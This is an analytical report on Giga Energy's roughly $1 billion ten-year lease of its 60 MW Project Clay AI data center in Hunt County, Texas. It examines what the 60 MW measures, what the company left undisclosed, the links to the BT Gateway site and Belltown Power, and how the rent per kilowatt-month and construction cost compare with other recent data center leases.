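# Giga Energy's $1 billion lease for a Texas AI data center (Project Clay)

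## What Giga Energy announced in November 2026

Giga Energy, a Houston company that began in Bitcoin mining, is building an AI data center called Project Clay in Hunt County, Texas. On 17 November 2026, Giga said that a US company that rents out AI computing had signed a 10-year lease on the site, worth about $1 billion. Giga did not name the tenant.

*Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease* (Bacudo, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the terms. The 60-megawatt campus covers roughly 30 acres, and Giga will develop, own and operate it for the tenant. Construction began in July 2026, and Giga expects the facility to be ready for service in spring 2027, after a build of less than eight months. According to EnergyCapital HTX, a Houston energy news site, the campus is about 55 miles northeast of Dallas and is the first to use GigaBase, Giga's new system of factory-built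 power, cooling and computing modules.

Giga appears to have used three names for the project. According to EconoTimes' *Giga Energy Secures About $1 Billion Lease for Texas AI Data Center* (2026), Giga put out two releases on 17 November, first about "Project Marl" and then about "Project Clay", with the same lease terms in both. Giga's page for local residents, *Hunt County BT Gateway Data Center*, describes a 30-acre campus that closely matches Clay. The company expected on that page to be "up and running by mid-2027", a little later than the spring date it gave in November. The two dates may refer to different milestones, since a landlord can have power and cooling ready weeks before the tenant finishes installing and testing equipment.

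Giga also used the announcement to answer critics of data centers. Texans have been arguing about how these sites get their electricity and who pays for the grid upgrades. Bacudo reports that Giga tied the project to priorities set out by Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, including dedicated infrastructure and the protection of local resources. In line with these priorities, Giga promised to use power from underused capacity, cool the site without local water, create 24 permanent jobs and generate "millions of dollars" a year in tax revenue. These claims all come from Giga, which stands to gain from the project, and the tenant is unnamed, so it can't be asked to confirm them.

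### What the landlord supplies and what the tenant brings

In a lease of this kind, the landlord normally provides the land, the grid connection, the building, the equipment that steps down the voltage and distributes the power, backup generators, and cooling. The tenant's responsibility begins at the rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. The tenant supplies the AI chips, servers, networking and software, and has to find the customers who pay for the computing.

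Giga Energy says it is putting up a metal building in Hunt County for the computers, with supporting electrical and cooling equipment and a sound wall around the outside. It says it is also investing in the dedicated feeds (power lines for this site alone) and grid upgrades that the campus needs.

Giga Energy makes much of the equipment it offers in its own factories. The central GigaBase product is the GigaPod, a 45-foot module with built-in cooling and redundant power. Giga also sells a switchgear module that distributes electricity from the utility to the rest of the site. The GigaPod seems to be a housing for whatever racks the customer chooses, since Giga advertises it as suitable for both dense liquid-cooled racks and lighter air-cooled ones. It therefore may not include chips, even though Giga calls it an "AI compute module".

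Other recent leases divide the work the same way. When the data center developer Hut 8 leased part of its Beacon Point campus in Texas in May 2026, it said that its client would install the computing equipment, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Hut 8 signs about US$10 billion AI data centre lease in Texas* (2026). Giga has not specified who buys the chips for Project Clay, but the project's annual rent per megawatt is slightly below Hut 8's, so it very probably covers the building and its systems but not the computers.

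The tenant is an AI cloud provider, or neocloud, which is a company that fills data centers with AI chips and rents out the computing to others. TensorWave, for example, is a neocloud that has leased a site elsewhere in Texas. The site will have room for tens of thousands of chips made by AMD, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Advises TensorWave in $6.5 Billion AI Data Center Lease*. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also rent out AI computing, but they can pay their rent from other large businesses, while a neocloud relies mostly on renting out computing.

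Giga is relying on one tenant to pay rent for ten years, while the tenant has to keep finding customers for chips that will look outdated well before the lease ends.

### What 60 megawatts measures

The industry sells data center space by electrical capacity rather than floor area, because power limits how many chips a building can run. A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, equal to 1,000 kilowatts. A site drawing 60 MW for an hour uses 60 megawatt-hours of energy.

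Household comparisons give a rough sense of Project Clay's 60 MW, but they depend heavily on how much power each home is assumed to use. EnergyCapital HTX equates 60 MW with about 15,000 Texas homes at peak demand, or 4 kilowatts each, which is plausible for a hot afternoon with the air conditioning on. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* equates 10 gigawatts (10,000 MW) with seven million homes, or about 1.4 kilowatts each. At that rate, Project Clay would match 42,000 homes.

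A more important ambiguity is whether the 60 MW refers to IT load or facility load, which Giga's announcement does not make clear. The IT load is the power used by the computers alone. The facility load is everything the site draws, including the cooling and the electricity lost as heat in transformers and cables, so it is always larger. Lease announcements use both measures. The law firm Davis Polk's *CleanSpark 175 MW, $6.6 billion data center development lease agreement* specifies 175 MW of "critical IT load" for a site in Georgia, while the 222 MW that Foley & Lardner give for TensorWave's site is "total facility power".

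Hut 8's figures show how far apart the two can be. Quartz (2026) puts the company's leased AI capacity at 949 MW, backed by 1,330 MW of capacity from utilities, or 1.4 MW at the grid connection for every megawatt leased. Applying that ratio to Project Clay gives two rather different data centers:

- If 60 MW is the IT load, the site needs a grid connection of about 84 MW.
- If 60 MW is the facility load, only about 43 MW reaches the computers.

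The true gap is probably narrower, since a developer may secure more utility capacity than its site ever draws at once. The tenant pays the same $1 billion in either case, so on Hut 8's ratio, the price per usable megawatt and the number of chips the tenant can run both differ by 40 percent. Whether the 60 MW refers to facility load or IT load could also decide which grid rules apply. Texas has special rules for "large loads", customers of 75 MW or more. A facility load of 60 MW is below that threshold, but an IT load of 60 MW would reach it if cooling and losses added 25 percent.

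Giga's product sizes are consistent with 60 MW being either the IT load or the whole site's power. Giga Energy's *GigaBase* describes a system sold in blocks of 8.4 MW of IT load. Seven blocks come to 58.8 MW, which Giga might well have rounded up to 60. Six blocks come to 50.4 MW, and another 9.6 MW for cooling and losses would bring the whole site to exactly 60 MW.

On either reading, Project Clay is small by the standards of 2026. Orrick's *Megawatts to Megabytes* (2025), a law firm's industry guide, uses "hyperscale" only for data centers that need 100 MW or more. Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reports that Hut 8's Beacon Point campus has approval for as much as 1 gigawatt. That is nearly 17 times the size of Project Clay. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI leased a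 campus in Ohio from SB Energy, a SoftBank company. At 10 gigawatts, that campus is more than 160 times the size of Project Clay.

### What Giga did not disclose

Giga announced the lease's length (ten years), value ($1 billion) and capacity (60 MW), but these figures are not enough to judge the lease as an investment. Giga left out at least six things that a lender or a county official would want to know.

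- The tenant's name. Secrecy on this point is common, and Hut 8 withheld the name of its Beacon Point tenant too. But Hut 8 did call that tenant a "high-investment-grade company", meaning one that credit-rating agencies consider very likely to pay its debts. Giga gave only its tenant's country and line of business. Some neoclouds are happy to be public: Fluidstack announced its own lease with Hut 8 under its own name, as Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8* (2025) records.

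- The rent schedule. The $1 billion is a total. Giga has not published the rent for the first year, any annual increases, or the date on which payments begin. Nor is it clear which running costs the tenant covers. Beacon Point has a triple-net lease, under which, as The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease* explains, the tenant pays operating expenses, taxes and insurance on top of the rent. If Giga has to meet those costs out of its $1 billion, the deal is worth a good deal less to it than a triple-net lease of the same size.

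- Renewal options. These give a tenant the right to stay on after the first term, and they can more than double the sum that a landlord advertises. Fluidstack has three five-year options, which according to Cooley would raise the value of its lease from $7 billion to about $17.7 billion. For CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that also leases out data centers, extensions would lift a $6.6 billion lease to $11.6 billion, as reported in The Block's *CleanSpark signs $6.6 billion, 20-year data center lease* (2026). No tenant owes that extra money until it chooses to stay. Giga quoted its $1 billion for the ten years alone, so its headline is at least free of this kind of inflation, but nobody outside the deal knows whether the tenant can extend or take more space.

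- Guarantees. A guarantor is a stronger company that promises to pay if the tenant cannot. Outside support of this general kind exists at the top of the market: the chipmaker Nvidia is backing the financing for the first 5 gigawatts of OpenAI's Ohio campus, according to Kanchwala. Giga has mentioned no backer for its tenant. For a neocloud with a short history, a guarantee could matter more than anything else in the contract.

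- The lenders. Developers commonly borrow to build and use the signed lease to reassure the bank. Giga has not said who is financing Project Clay, how much of the money is debt, or whether the loans were in place when construction began in July, four months before it announced a tenant.

- The total cost. Without it there is no way to work out what return $1 billion in rent represents. The nearest thing to a figure is an estimate of $384 million in a Texas state record for BT Gateway, which EconoTimes found but could not tie firmly to the leased site.

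## The company and the site in public records

At 60 MW, Project Clay would be larger than any site Giga Energy lists by name and equal to about a third of the total capacity the company says it has built. Most of those earlier sites probably mined Bitcoin, and Bitcoin mining tolerates power cuts far better than an AI cloud does.

### From flared gas to transformers

Brent Whitehead and Matt Lohstroh founded Giga in 2019 while students at Texas A&M University. NBC Connecticut reported that Whitehead came from an oil and gas family and that Lohstroh was a finance student with a passion for Bitcoin. They started with about $50,000, which was all the money they had and came from lawn care and landscaping businesses they ran in high school, according to Texas A&M University's *How two former students started mining bitcoin fueled by flared natural gas* (2022).

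Whitehead and Lohstroh planned to mine Bitcoin with gas that oil companies were wasting. Oil wells often bring up natural gas too, and operators who can't sell it usually burn it off at the well, a practice called flaring. Giga instead used the gas to run a generator that powered a shipping container full of mining computers, which earn new coins by rapidly performing huge numbers of calculations. Whitehead and Lohstroh built the first container in the backyard of Whitehead's parents in Buna, in East Texas. By early 2022 they had a workshop in Beaumont, had mined about $4 million worth of Bitcoin, and could build a container in about four days. Giga took the same method to Argentina in 2024, according to Slashdot's *Texan Bitcoiners Start Mining In Argentina Using Flared Excess Gas*.

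Giga moved into manufacturing because it couldn't get parts on time. Prusak (2026), in *Why I am joining Giga as Chief Business Officer and interim CFO*, writes that the founders responded to each bottleneck by taking over the part of the supply chain that caused it. They built their own containers first, then transformers (which change the voltage of electricity) and switchboards (which divide it among circuits), and later whole data center systems. Prusak is a Giga executive explaining why he took the job, so his account is flattering, but the order is consistent with the company's other accounts.

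In December 2025, Giga Energy (2025) announced a 60,000-square-foot transformer factory in Houston, ten times the size of the Beaumont workshop. It planned to start production there in early 2026. Giga Energy's *A new look to fix an old industry problem* lists customers including Nvidia, the neocloud CoreWeave, and Riot and Marathon Digital, two of the largest public Bitcoin miners. Around the end of 2025, Giga was also still recruiting for its "bitcoin mining business", its first market, in a job advertisement titled *Senior Account Executive, Bitcoin*.

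Giga did all this with very little outside money. Lohstroh told The Information, a technology news site, that the company had raised $3.4 million in equity and borrowed less than $5 million, while earning more than $270 million in revenue over its lifetime. If BT Gateway is Project Clay, and the $384 million estimate in the state record is roughly right, this site alone will cost more than all the revenue Giga had earned by the time of that interview. Revenue also has to cover the company's other expenses, so most of the construction money very likely comes from outside lenders or investors.

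Giga's recent hires are consistent with this. In May 2026, Giga Energy (2026) announced that Angad Sandhu, formerly a director of data center infrastructure at Google, would be its chief technology officer. Prusak, formerly chief commercial officer at Hut 8, joined in August and named raising capital as his first priority. Hut 8's Beacon Point lease is a useful comparison for Clay's.

### What Giga has built

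Giga measures its record in two ways: the equipment it has delivered and the sites it has developed.

Giga said in December 2025 that it had delivered 1.8 gigawatts (GW) of equipment. By April 2026, Giga Energy's *About Us* put the figure at 6.5 GW, and by September, Giga Energy's *Build AI data centers faster* put it at more than 7 GW. If these figures are comparable, Giga delivered nearly three times as much equipment in those nine months as in its first six years.

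The new Houston factory can't easily account for that rise. Giga expected it to reach 3,000 transformers a year, with a combined capacity of 15 GW, or about 5 MW each. At the initial rate of about 1,000 a year, the factory would produce 5 GW in a full year, and by September it had been open for at most nine months. Switchboards from Giga's factory in Long Beach, California, and equipment from its overseas suppliers may account for the rest. Some of the rise may also come from inconsistent reporting. Giga described the 1.8 GW as "sold" in one place and "delivered" in another, and a copy of Giga Energy's *AI Infrastructure* from April 2026 still listed 4.5 GW when *About Us* listed 6.5 GW.

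Even an accurate total would be weak evidence that Giga can build a data center. Giga sells substation transformers, smaller transformers that sit beside the building, and switchboards, and the same power can pass through all three. If Giga adds up the capacity of each item, equipping one 60 MW campus could add 180 MW to the total.

Giga's figure for sites, which is closer to the work at Project Clay, has hardly changed. It was 175 MW in December 2025 and "175+" in September 2026, with another 500 MW in the pipeline both times. Clay would be about an eighth of that pipeline. Giga's description of the 175 MW has changed more, from "developed" in December to "operational" in April and "data centers built" in September.

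Giga Energy's *Powered Land* lists 175+ MW as energized, meaning connected and supplied with power, and counts 18 sites built. But the same page names 16 projects under a heading about energized sites, and their capacities, from 10 to 40 MW each, add up to 391 MW. Perhaps the list includes sites that Giga has sold, only supplied with equipment, or hasn't finished. The count of 18 sites also differs from the 16 named projects. It matches the number of entries in the *About Us* list, which may be a coincidence, since four of those entries are Giga's own factories and offices.

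Giga doesn't specify what its 175 MW of sites do, but the evidence points mostly to Bitcoin:

- Giga spent its early years building and running Bitcoin mines, and it was still selling to miners when it first gave the 175 MW figure.
- Its containers were designed for mining. Sandhu, in *Angad Sandhu joins Giga*, calls one of them, the Hydrobox, Giga's Bitcoin mining container. It holds power distribution, computers and cooling in a single unit.
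- GigaBase, the system that Giga designed for AI, has no finished sites, since Project Clay is the first to use it.
- Bitcoin Products' *Giga Energy*, an anonymous directory of mining companies, credits Giga with more than 150 MW. This is weak evidence, since the directory gives no source and the number may simply be an older version of Giga's own.

Some of the 175 MW may be for AI. The Information reported that Giga also builds its own data centers with Nvidia chips and planned to expand that business quickly. But AI seems unlikely to account for most of the total.

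An AI data center has to be much more reliable than a Bitcoin mine. When a mine loses power, its owner loses little more than the coins it would have mined during the outage, so many mines have no backup generators. When an AI cloud loses power, its customers may lose work in progress, and they expect the service to stay up. Giga's earlier sites are decent evidence that it can find power and get equipment running, but much weaker evidence that it can keep an AI data center running for ten years.

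### Is Project Clay the same site as BT Gateway?

Reports of Giga's announcement place Project Clay in Hunt County but give no address. The most likely site is BT Gateway, a data center near Royse City. If the two are the same, public records give its location, building size and estimated cost, which the announcement left out.

Giga's first release used the name "Project Marl", but the company's newsroom used "Clay". EconoTimes could not establish whether these were two projects or one project misnamed in the first release. One project is much more likely, because Bacudo and EnergyCapital HTX both reported a single deal, and Giga would surely have advertised a second lease on these terms, which would have brought the total to $2 billion. Marl and clay are both types of earth, so Giga may be using such names for several sites and have put the wrong one in the release.

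The main public document is the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026). Texas requires owners to register commercial construction so the state can check that buildings are accessible to disabled people. The registration is therefore good evidence that somebody planned a building at a particular address, but weaker evidence of the cost, because that figure is an estimate supplied with the filing.

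The BT Gateway registration, dated 23 June 2026, covers a new 100,000-square-foot data center at 4989 County Road 2656, Royse City, with an estimated cost of $384 million. It is unclear what that sum includes. The tenant and the design firm are both listed as "Not Assigned". The filing indicates that the tenant is not providing the construction money, though this may be only because there was no tenant in June. It mentions neither Clay nor Marl.

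Giga's page for local residents, Giga Energy's *BT Gateway Data Center*, fills much of the gap between the filing and the announcement.

| | Project Clay announcement | Giga's BT Gateway page | State record for BT Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| County | Hunt | Hunt | Hunt |
| Land | About 30 acres | 30 acres | Not given |
| Building | Not given | Metal building, no size | 100,000 square feet |
| Power | 60 MW | Not given | Not given |
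| Permanent jobs | 24 | 20 to 24 | Not given |
| Salaries | $116,000 to $180,000 | $116,000 to $180,000 | Not given |
| Construction jobs | About 300 | More than 300 | Not given |
| Yearly local water use | About two homes | About two homes | Not given |
| Start of work | July 2026 | July 2026 (grading) | 1 August 2026 |
| Tenant | Unnamed AI cloud provider | Not mentioned | "Not Assigned" |

The announcement closely matches Giga's page. Both give a July start and the same salary range, to the nearest thousand dollars. The August date in the state filing doesn't really conflict with a July start, since a company can grade land before it starts on the building.

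Project Clay is almost certainly BT Gateway. The matching jobs, salaries and water use could show only that the two sites share a design, since Giga might use the same estimates for every 30-acre campus it plans. But Giga describes BT Gateway as a GigaBase data center, and Clay is the first site to use GigaBase. If they were different places, Giga would have had to start two GigaBase campuses of the same size in the same county in the same month, and then announce only one of them as the first.

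Giga may have used a fourth name for the site, "Project Royse". *Powered Land* lists it at 40 MW, but it doesn't appear on the April list in *About Us*. The name suggests Royse City, but Giga lists Project Royse as energized, and BT Gateway was still under construction. The sizes don't match either, unless Giga was counting only the power that reaches the computers. Project Royse could equally be a separate, older site.

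Newer records strengthen the match but don't confirm it. By mid-November the state record listed the owner as Giga AFM LLC, which ties the filing directly to Giga. But EconoTimes found the tenant still listed as "Not Assigned" after Giga had announced the lease, and no later copy of the record mentions Clay. A Giga release giving Clay's address or a notice of the lease in the county's property records would confirm the match.

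### Belltown Power and the change of owner

Giga does not seem to have started this project. When the state registered BT Gateway in June, the owner was BT Gateway Data Center LLC of Farmers Branch, a Dallas suburb. *Plans Filed for 100,000 sq ft Data Center Near Dallas, Texas* (Oladimeji, 2026) reported that this company shared an address with Belltown Power, a renewable energy developer. "BT" is presumably short for Belltown.

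Belltown has more than 3 GW of renewable projects in operation or development and recently moved into data centers. In 2025 it announced plans for six Texas sites totaling 1.425 GW. By July 2026 it listed ten sites totaling 4.1 GW, most of them around Dallas and Fort Worth. Its plans include a 1.5 GW campus on 900 acres in Leon County, with its own gas power and a grid connection. Belltown reportedly also considered a site at Quinlan, elsewhere in Hunt County, but withdrew it. BT Gateway is far smaller than the portfolio's average site, which is about 410 MW.

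A renewable developer already knows how to find land near power lines, negotiate with landowners and apply to a utility for a connection. It can do the same for a data center and then sell the prepared site to a company that wants to build one. This probably happened at BT Gateway, since Giga had the factories and, eventually, the tenant.

The state records show the order of events but not the terms. A copy from late July still listed BT Gateway Data Center LLC as the owner. On 18 November, EconoTimes found Giga AFM LLC listed as the owner. A later copy on Zabalist, a site that tracks construction filings, also lists Giga AFM LLC (*BT Gateway Data Center in ROYSE CITY, TX*). The owner entry therefore changed between late July and mid-November, after Giga had begun work on the land.

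Giga was probably involved well before the record changed. It says it commissioned three environmental studies of the site, on contamination, wildlife habitat and wetlands, and that all were complete before it broke ground in July. Those studies would have taken some time, so Giga may have been working on the project even before Belltown's affiliate registered it on 23 June. The late change of owner in the record may just reflect slow paperwork.

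No deed, sale price or date of sale has been found. Zabalist cites local coverage that Giga took over the development from Belltown's company, BT Gateway Data Center LLC. Developers often put each project in its own company to keep its debts and contracts separate from the rest of the business. The takeover could mean that Giga bought the land from that company, took over only the construction plans, or formed a joint venture. Giga says it will own the campus, so an outright purchase is the simplest explanation. If Belltown kept a share instead, it would receive some of the tenant's $1 billion.

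## What the lease pays per megawatt

Project Clay's tenant will pay Giga an average of about $139 a month for each kilowatt it leases. The industry compares data center leases by this figure, the rent per kilowatt-month, because it removes most of the effect of a site's size and a lease's length. The calculation takes three steps:

1. $1 billion over ten years is $100 million a year.
2. $100 million a year for 60 MW is about $1.67 million per megawatt per year.
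3. Dividing that by 12 months and by 1,000 kilowatts gives about $139 per kilowatt-month.

EconoTimes gives the lease's value as "about $1 billion", which could mean anything from $950 million to $1.05 billion. The rent would then be between $132 and $146.

Whether the 60 MW is IT load or facility load matters much more. If it is facility load, the tenant gets fewer usable kilowatts for the same money, and the difference depends on the site. Hut 8 secured 1.4 MW from its utilities for every megawatt of IT load. Fleet Data Centers, which is building a 200 MW data center in Nevada, planned on 230 MW of utility capacity, a ratio of 1.15.

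| Facility load per MW of IT load | IT load at Project Clay | Rent per kilowatt-month of IT load |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (the 60 MW is all IT load) | 60 MW | $139 |
| 1.15 (Fleet's ratio) | 52 MW | $160 |
| 1.3 | 46 MW | $181 |
| 1.4 (Hut 8's ratio) | 43 MW | $194 |

A ratio of 1.3 is a reasonable middle value, so the rent is either about $139 or about $181, depending on what Giga meant.

### Comparison with Hut 8's Beacon Point lease

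Hut 8 has published far more about its Beacon Point lease than Giga has about Project Clay. The tenant will pay $9.8 billion over 15 years for 352 MW of IT load, with rent rising 3 percent a year (Hut 8, 2026). That averages about $155 per kilowatt-month, 11 percent more than Giga's $139.

But the rent rises 3% a year, so it starts below the average and ends above it. If the first year's rent is R, the fifteen years add up to about 18.6 × R. Setting that equal to $9.8 billion gives a first-year rent of $527 million, or about $125 per kilowatt-month. By the fifteenth year, the rent reaches about $189 per kilowatt-month.

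Hut 8's figures support this estimate. The company puts the lease at $25.1 billion if the tenant takes all three five-year renewals. Rent that starts at $527 million a year and rises 3 percent annually also totals $25.1 billion over 30 years.

Giga hasn't disclosed whether the rent rises during the lease. If it is flat, the tenant pays $139 per kilowatt-month throughout. If it rises by 3 percent a year, the tenant pays about $121 per kilowatt-month in the first year, or $87 million in total, and about $158 per kilowatt-month in the tenth. Some increase is likely, because Realty Income, a property investment company, describes annual increases as customary in the 15- to 20-year leases that hyperscalers sign, and at least one recent ten-year lease to a neocloud has them too.

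Hut 8's lease runs five years longer than Giga's, and those extra years are expensive, which raises its average. Over its first ten years, the Beacon Point lease averages about $143 per kilowatt-month, 3 percent above Giga's figure. The rounding in "about $1 billion" could account for that difference. The two landlords are therefore charging almost the same rent if Giga's 60 MW is IT load, but Giga is charging about a quarter more if it is facility load.

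In July 2026, Hut 8 (2026) announced that the same tenant had leased another 352 MW at Beacon Point, again for $9.8 billion over 15 years and on substantially the same terms. The matching price makes it less likely that the first lease was unusually cheap or expensive, but two leases with one tenant at one campus are still limited evidence of a market price.

### Other recent leases

Several other landlords have published enough to calculate their rents.

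CleanSpark (2026) leased 175 MW of IT load at Sandersville, Georgia, for $6.6 billion over 20 years. The rent also rises each year, by an amount CleanSpark doesn't state. CleanSpark puts the total at $11.6 billion with ten more years of renewals, which is consistent with an increase of about 3 percent a year.

Applied Digital, a Dallas data center developer, signed two 15-year leases with hyperscalers. One is worth $7.5 billion for 300 MW at its Delta Forge 1 campus (Chowdhry, 2026, *Applied Digital*), and the other is worth $5.2 billion for 210 MW at Delta Forge 2 (The Energy Mag, *Applied Digital Signs $5.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease*).

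Riot, the Bitcoin miner that Giga lists as a customer, has two very different leases at Rockdale, Texas. The Energy Mag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reports that the chipmaker AMD leased 25 MW for ten years for about $311 million. Pulse 2.0's *Riot Platforms Signs 241MW Of AI Data Center Leases* reports that an AI developer leased 191 MW for 20 years for about $9.1 billion.

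WhiteFiber's North Carolina lease is the most similar to Project Clay's. WhiteFiber signed it with Nscale, a neocloud, in December 2025 (WhiteFiber, 2025). Converge Digest's *WhiteFiber Secures $865M 40 MW AI Colocation Deal with Nscale* gives a ten-year term with annual increases of 3 percent.

The last column of the table compares the leases over their first ten years, assuming rent rises 3 percent a year in the longer ones. Hut 8 has confirmed that rate. The renewal values imply it for CleanSpark and Riot's 20-year lease, but it is only an assumption for Applied Digital.

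| Lease | Term | IT load | Total | Average rent per kilowatt-month | Average over first ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riot to AMD | 10 years | 25 MW | $311 million | $104 | $104 |
| Applied Digital, Delta Forge 2 | 15 years | 210 MW | $5.2 billion | $138 | $127 |
| Applied Digital, Delta Forge 1 | 15 years | 300 MW | $7.5 billion | $139 | $128 |
| CleanSpark, Sandersville | 20 years | 175 MW | $6.6 billion | $157 | $134 |
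| **Project Clay, if 60 MW is IT load** | 10 years | 60 MW | $1 billion | $139 | $139 |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point (each lease) | 15 years | 352 MW | $9.8 billion | $155 | $143 |
| Riot to an AI developer | 20 years | 191 MW | $9.1 billion | $199 | $169 |
| WhiteFiber to Nscale | 10 years | 40 MW | $865 million | $180 | $180 |
| **Project Clay, if 60 MW is facility load** | 10 years | 46 MW | $1 billion | $181 | $181 |

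Project Clay's rent would be mid-range at $139. At $181, it would be the highest in the table over the first ten years, but only slightly above WhiteFiber's.

The match with WhiteFiber is weak evidence that Giga's 60 MW is facility load. Landlords normally want more rent from a neocloud than from a hyperscaler with an excellent credit rating, and $139 would give Giga little or no premium over what Hut 8's tenant pays. But WhiteFiber's total includes one-off installation charges, and its rent probably covers some running costs that Hut 8's tenant pays separately. Without those charges and costs, WhiteFiber's figure would be lower and would match less closely.

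Nscale's other leases show that rent depends little on who the tenant is. Davis Polk's *Ionic Digital $2 billion lease agreement for hyperscale data center with Nscale* describes a ten-year lease of a 234 MW campus in Barstow, Texas, which works out at only $71 per kilowatt-month. Even if the 234 MW is facility load and Hut 8's ratio of 1.4 applies, the rent is about $100 per kilowatt-month of IT load. Ionic is a Bitcoin miner, so it may be leasing a site that Nscale has to convert at its own expense, whereas WhiteFiber is supplying finished space.

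All these figures come from landlords or their advisers, and landlords are more likely to publicize good leases than poor ones, so typical rents may be lower. But space is scarce. Compute Law Blog, citing the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, reports that vacancy in the Americas was 4.2 percent at the end of 2025 and that tenants had already committed to nearly 89 percent of the AI capacity under construction. A neocloud that wanted 60 MW by spring 2027 would have had few alternatives.

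### Why the headline totals mislead

Applied Digital's $7.5 billion lease pays the same rent as Giga's $1 billion lease, $139 per kilowatt-month. Its total is higher because the campus is five times as large and the lease is one and a half times as long. If Giga's tenant had signed for 20 years at the same rent, Giga could have announced a $2 billion lease without earning any more each year.

Annual rent increases make long leases look larger still, especially when a landlord counts the renewals. At Beacon Point, the first 15 years are worth $9.8 billion, and the next 15 would be worth $15.3 billion for the same building and power. Some of the difference would only make up for inflation.

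The total also depends on which running costs the rent has to cover. There are three common arrangements:

- In a triple-net lease, such as Hut 8's, the tenant pays these costs on top of the rent, normally including electricity.
- In a modified-gross lease, the landlord and tenant split these costs. WhiteFiber passes the cost of electricity and property taxes on to Nscale but presumably pays for some of the other running costs itself.
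- In a gross lease, the landlord pays most or all of the running costs and charges a higher rent to cover them.

Net operating income (NOI) is the rent a landlord keeps after the running costs it can't pass on to the tenant. Hut 8 expects $9.8 billion of NOI from a $9.8 billion lease, because its tenant pays nearly all the running costs. CleanSpark also expects to keep nearly 100 percent. Riot expects to keep $7.3 billion to $8.2 billion of its $9.1 billion, or 80 to 90 percent. Particle's *Riot Platforms Lands AMD AI Data-Center Lease After Buying Rockdale Site* gives an NOI of roughly $25 million a year for Riot's AMD lease, about 80 percent of the rent.

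Giga hasn't said which arrangement it has. If Giga keeps 80 to 90 percent of the rent, as Riot expects to, its $139 would fall to between $111 and $125, well below the $143 Hut 8 will keep over its first ten years.

Running at 60 MW all year, the site would use about 526,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. At an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour, that would cost $26 million, or about a quarter of the annual rent. Few landlords would take on that bill at a fixed rent for ten years, so the tenant very probably pays for its own power.

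Property tax is a smaller item. Giga Energy expects the campus to generate an average of $7.2 million a year in tax revenue, or $10 per kilowatt-month. Salaries for the 24 permanent staff would add roughly $3 million to $4 million a year. Giga will own and operate the campus, so it will probably employ at least some of these staff, but it may bill the tenant for them.

A landlord also receives the headline total only if the tenant stays and pays for the full term. Hut 8's chief executive told Reuters that the Beacon Point lease is "take-or-pay" with "no termination for convenience", so the tenant owes the rent whether or not it uses the space and can't leave just because its plans change. Applied Digital's 210 MW lease is also take-or-pay. Giga hasn't said whether its tenant has made the same commitment. If the tenant can leave early, Giga can expect at most $1 billion over the ten years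 and can count on less.

### Rent against construction cost

Project Clay will be unusually cheap to build if the $384 million estimate in the state record for BT Gateway is right. That comes to $6.4 million per megawatt if the 60 MW is all IT load, or $8.3 million if only 46 MW is.

Other developers expect to spend more. CleanSpark estimates that it will spend $10 million to $12 million per megawatt of IT load at Sandersville. At that rate, Project Clay would cost $600 million to $720 million with 60 MW of IT load, or about $460 million to $550 million with 46 MW.

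Borrowing at two other sites suggests costs at least as high. Hut 8 borrowed $4.25 billion for Beacon Point by selling notes. If all of that is for the first 352 MW, it is about $12 million per megawatt, excluding any of Hut 8's own money. Fleet borrowed $3.8 billion, or $19 million per megawatt, to pay for only part of its 200 MW project. Some of this debt may go toward fees and interest, so it is an imperfect guide to construction cost. Still, if Project Clay cost $19 million per megawatt, 60 MW would cost $1.14 billion, more than the tenant will pay in ten years.

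Much cheaper projects usually start with something already built, while Giga is starting from bare land. Riot planned to spend only $89.8 million on the 25 MW for AMD, or about $3.6 million per megawatt, because it was refitting an existing site.

The $384 million clearly covers more than the building itself. It works out at $3,840 per square foot, far more than a metal building costs on its own, so the estimate must include a lot of electrical and cooling equipment. It may still leave out:

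- the land;
- the dedicated power lines and grid upgrades;
- the road repairs that Giga has promised to fund;
- some of the factory-built modules, if whoever prepared the filing treated them as equipment rather than construction;
- interest and fees during construction.

The estimate may also be out of date. The state registered the project in June, almost five months before Giga announced the lease, so the figure may predate Giga's final design or its agreement with the tenant.

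Giga may also have lower costs. It makes its own transformers and switchboards, so it doesn't pay another manufacturer's profit margin on them, and a short build means less interest before the rent begins. But these savings would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. If the 60 MW is IT load, the filed figure is 36 to 47 percent below CleanSpark's range.

The gross yield, meaning one year's rent divided by the cost of the project, shows how much depends on the cost:

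| Cost estimate | Total cost | Gross yield on $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| State record | $384 million | 26% |
| CleanSpark's cost per MW, 46 MW of IT load | $460–550 million | 18–22% |
| CleanSpark's cost per MW, 60 MW of IT load | $600–720 million | 14–17% |

CleanSpark expects about $330 million a year from a project that should cost $1.75 billion to $2.1 billion, a yield of 16 to 19 percent. Giga might reasonably want a somewhat higher yield because its lease is shorter and its tenant is probably riskier. But 26 percent would be exceptional, which is another reason to suspect that $384 million isn't the full cost.

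These yields leave out overheads, income tax, interest and any running costs that Giga can't pass on, so they aren't profit margins. Giga also has to recover what it spent on the site, much of which will have gone on equipment that wears out. The yields are based on the average rent, so if the rent rises by 3 percent a year, the first-year yield is about an eighth lower.

Suppose Giga borrowed the whole cost at 5.875 percent, the rate on Fleet's notes, and repaid it in equal annual installments over the ten-year lease. If the project cost $384 million, the payments would be about $52 million a year, leaving nearly half the rent. If it cost $720 million, the payments would be about $97 million a year, leaving almost nothing. Giga would probably pay a higher rate than Fleet, whose tenant has a very strong credit rating.

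Giga may not need to repay everything within ten years, because the site should still be worth something when the lease ends in 2037. But it has less time than its competitors to recover its money from the first tenant. CleanSpark's 20-year lease will bring in more than three times its estimated construction cost, while Giga's $1 billion lease would bring in about one and a half times its cost if the site costs $600 million to $720 million to build. At that cost, much of Giga's profit would depend on whether the tenant renews or another company wants a ten-year-old data center in Hunt County.

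## What the tenant can run there, and the risk that it stops paying

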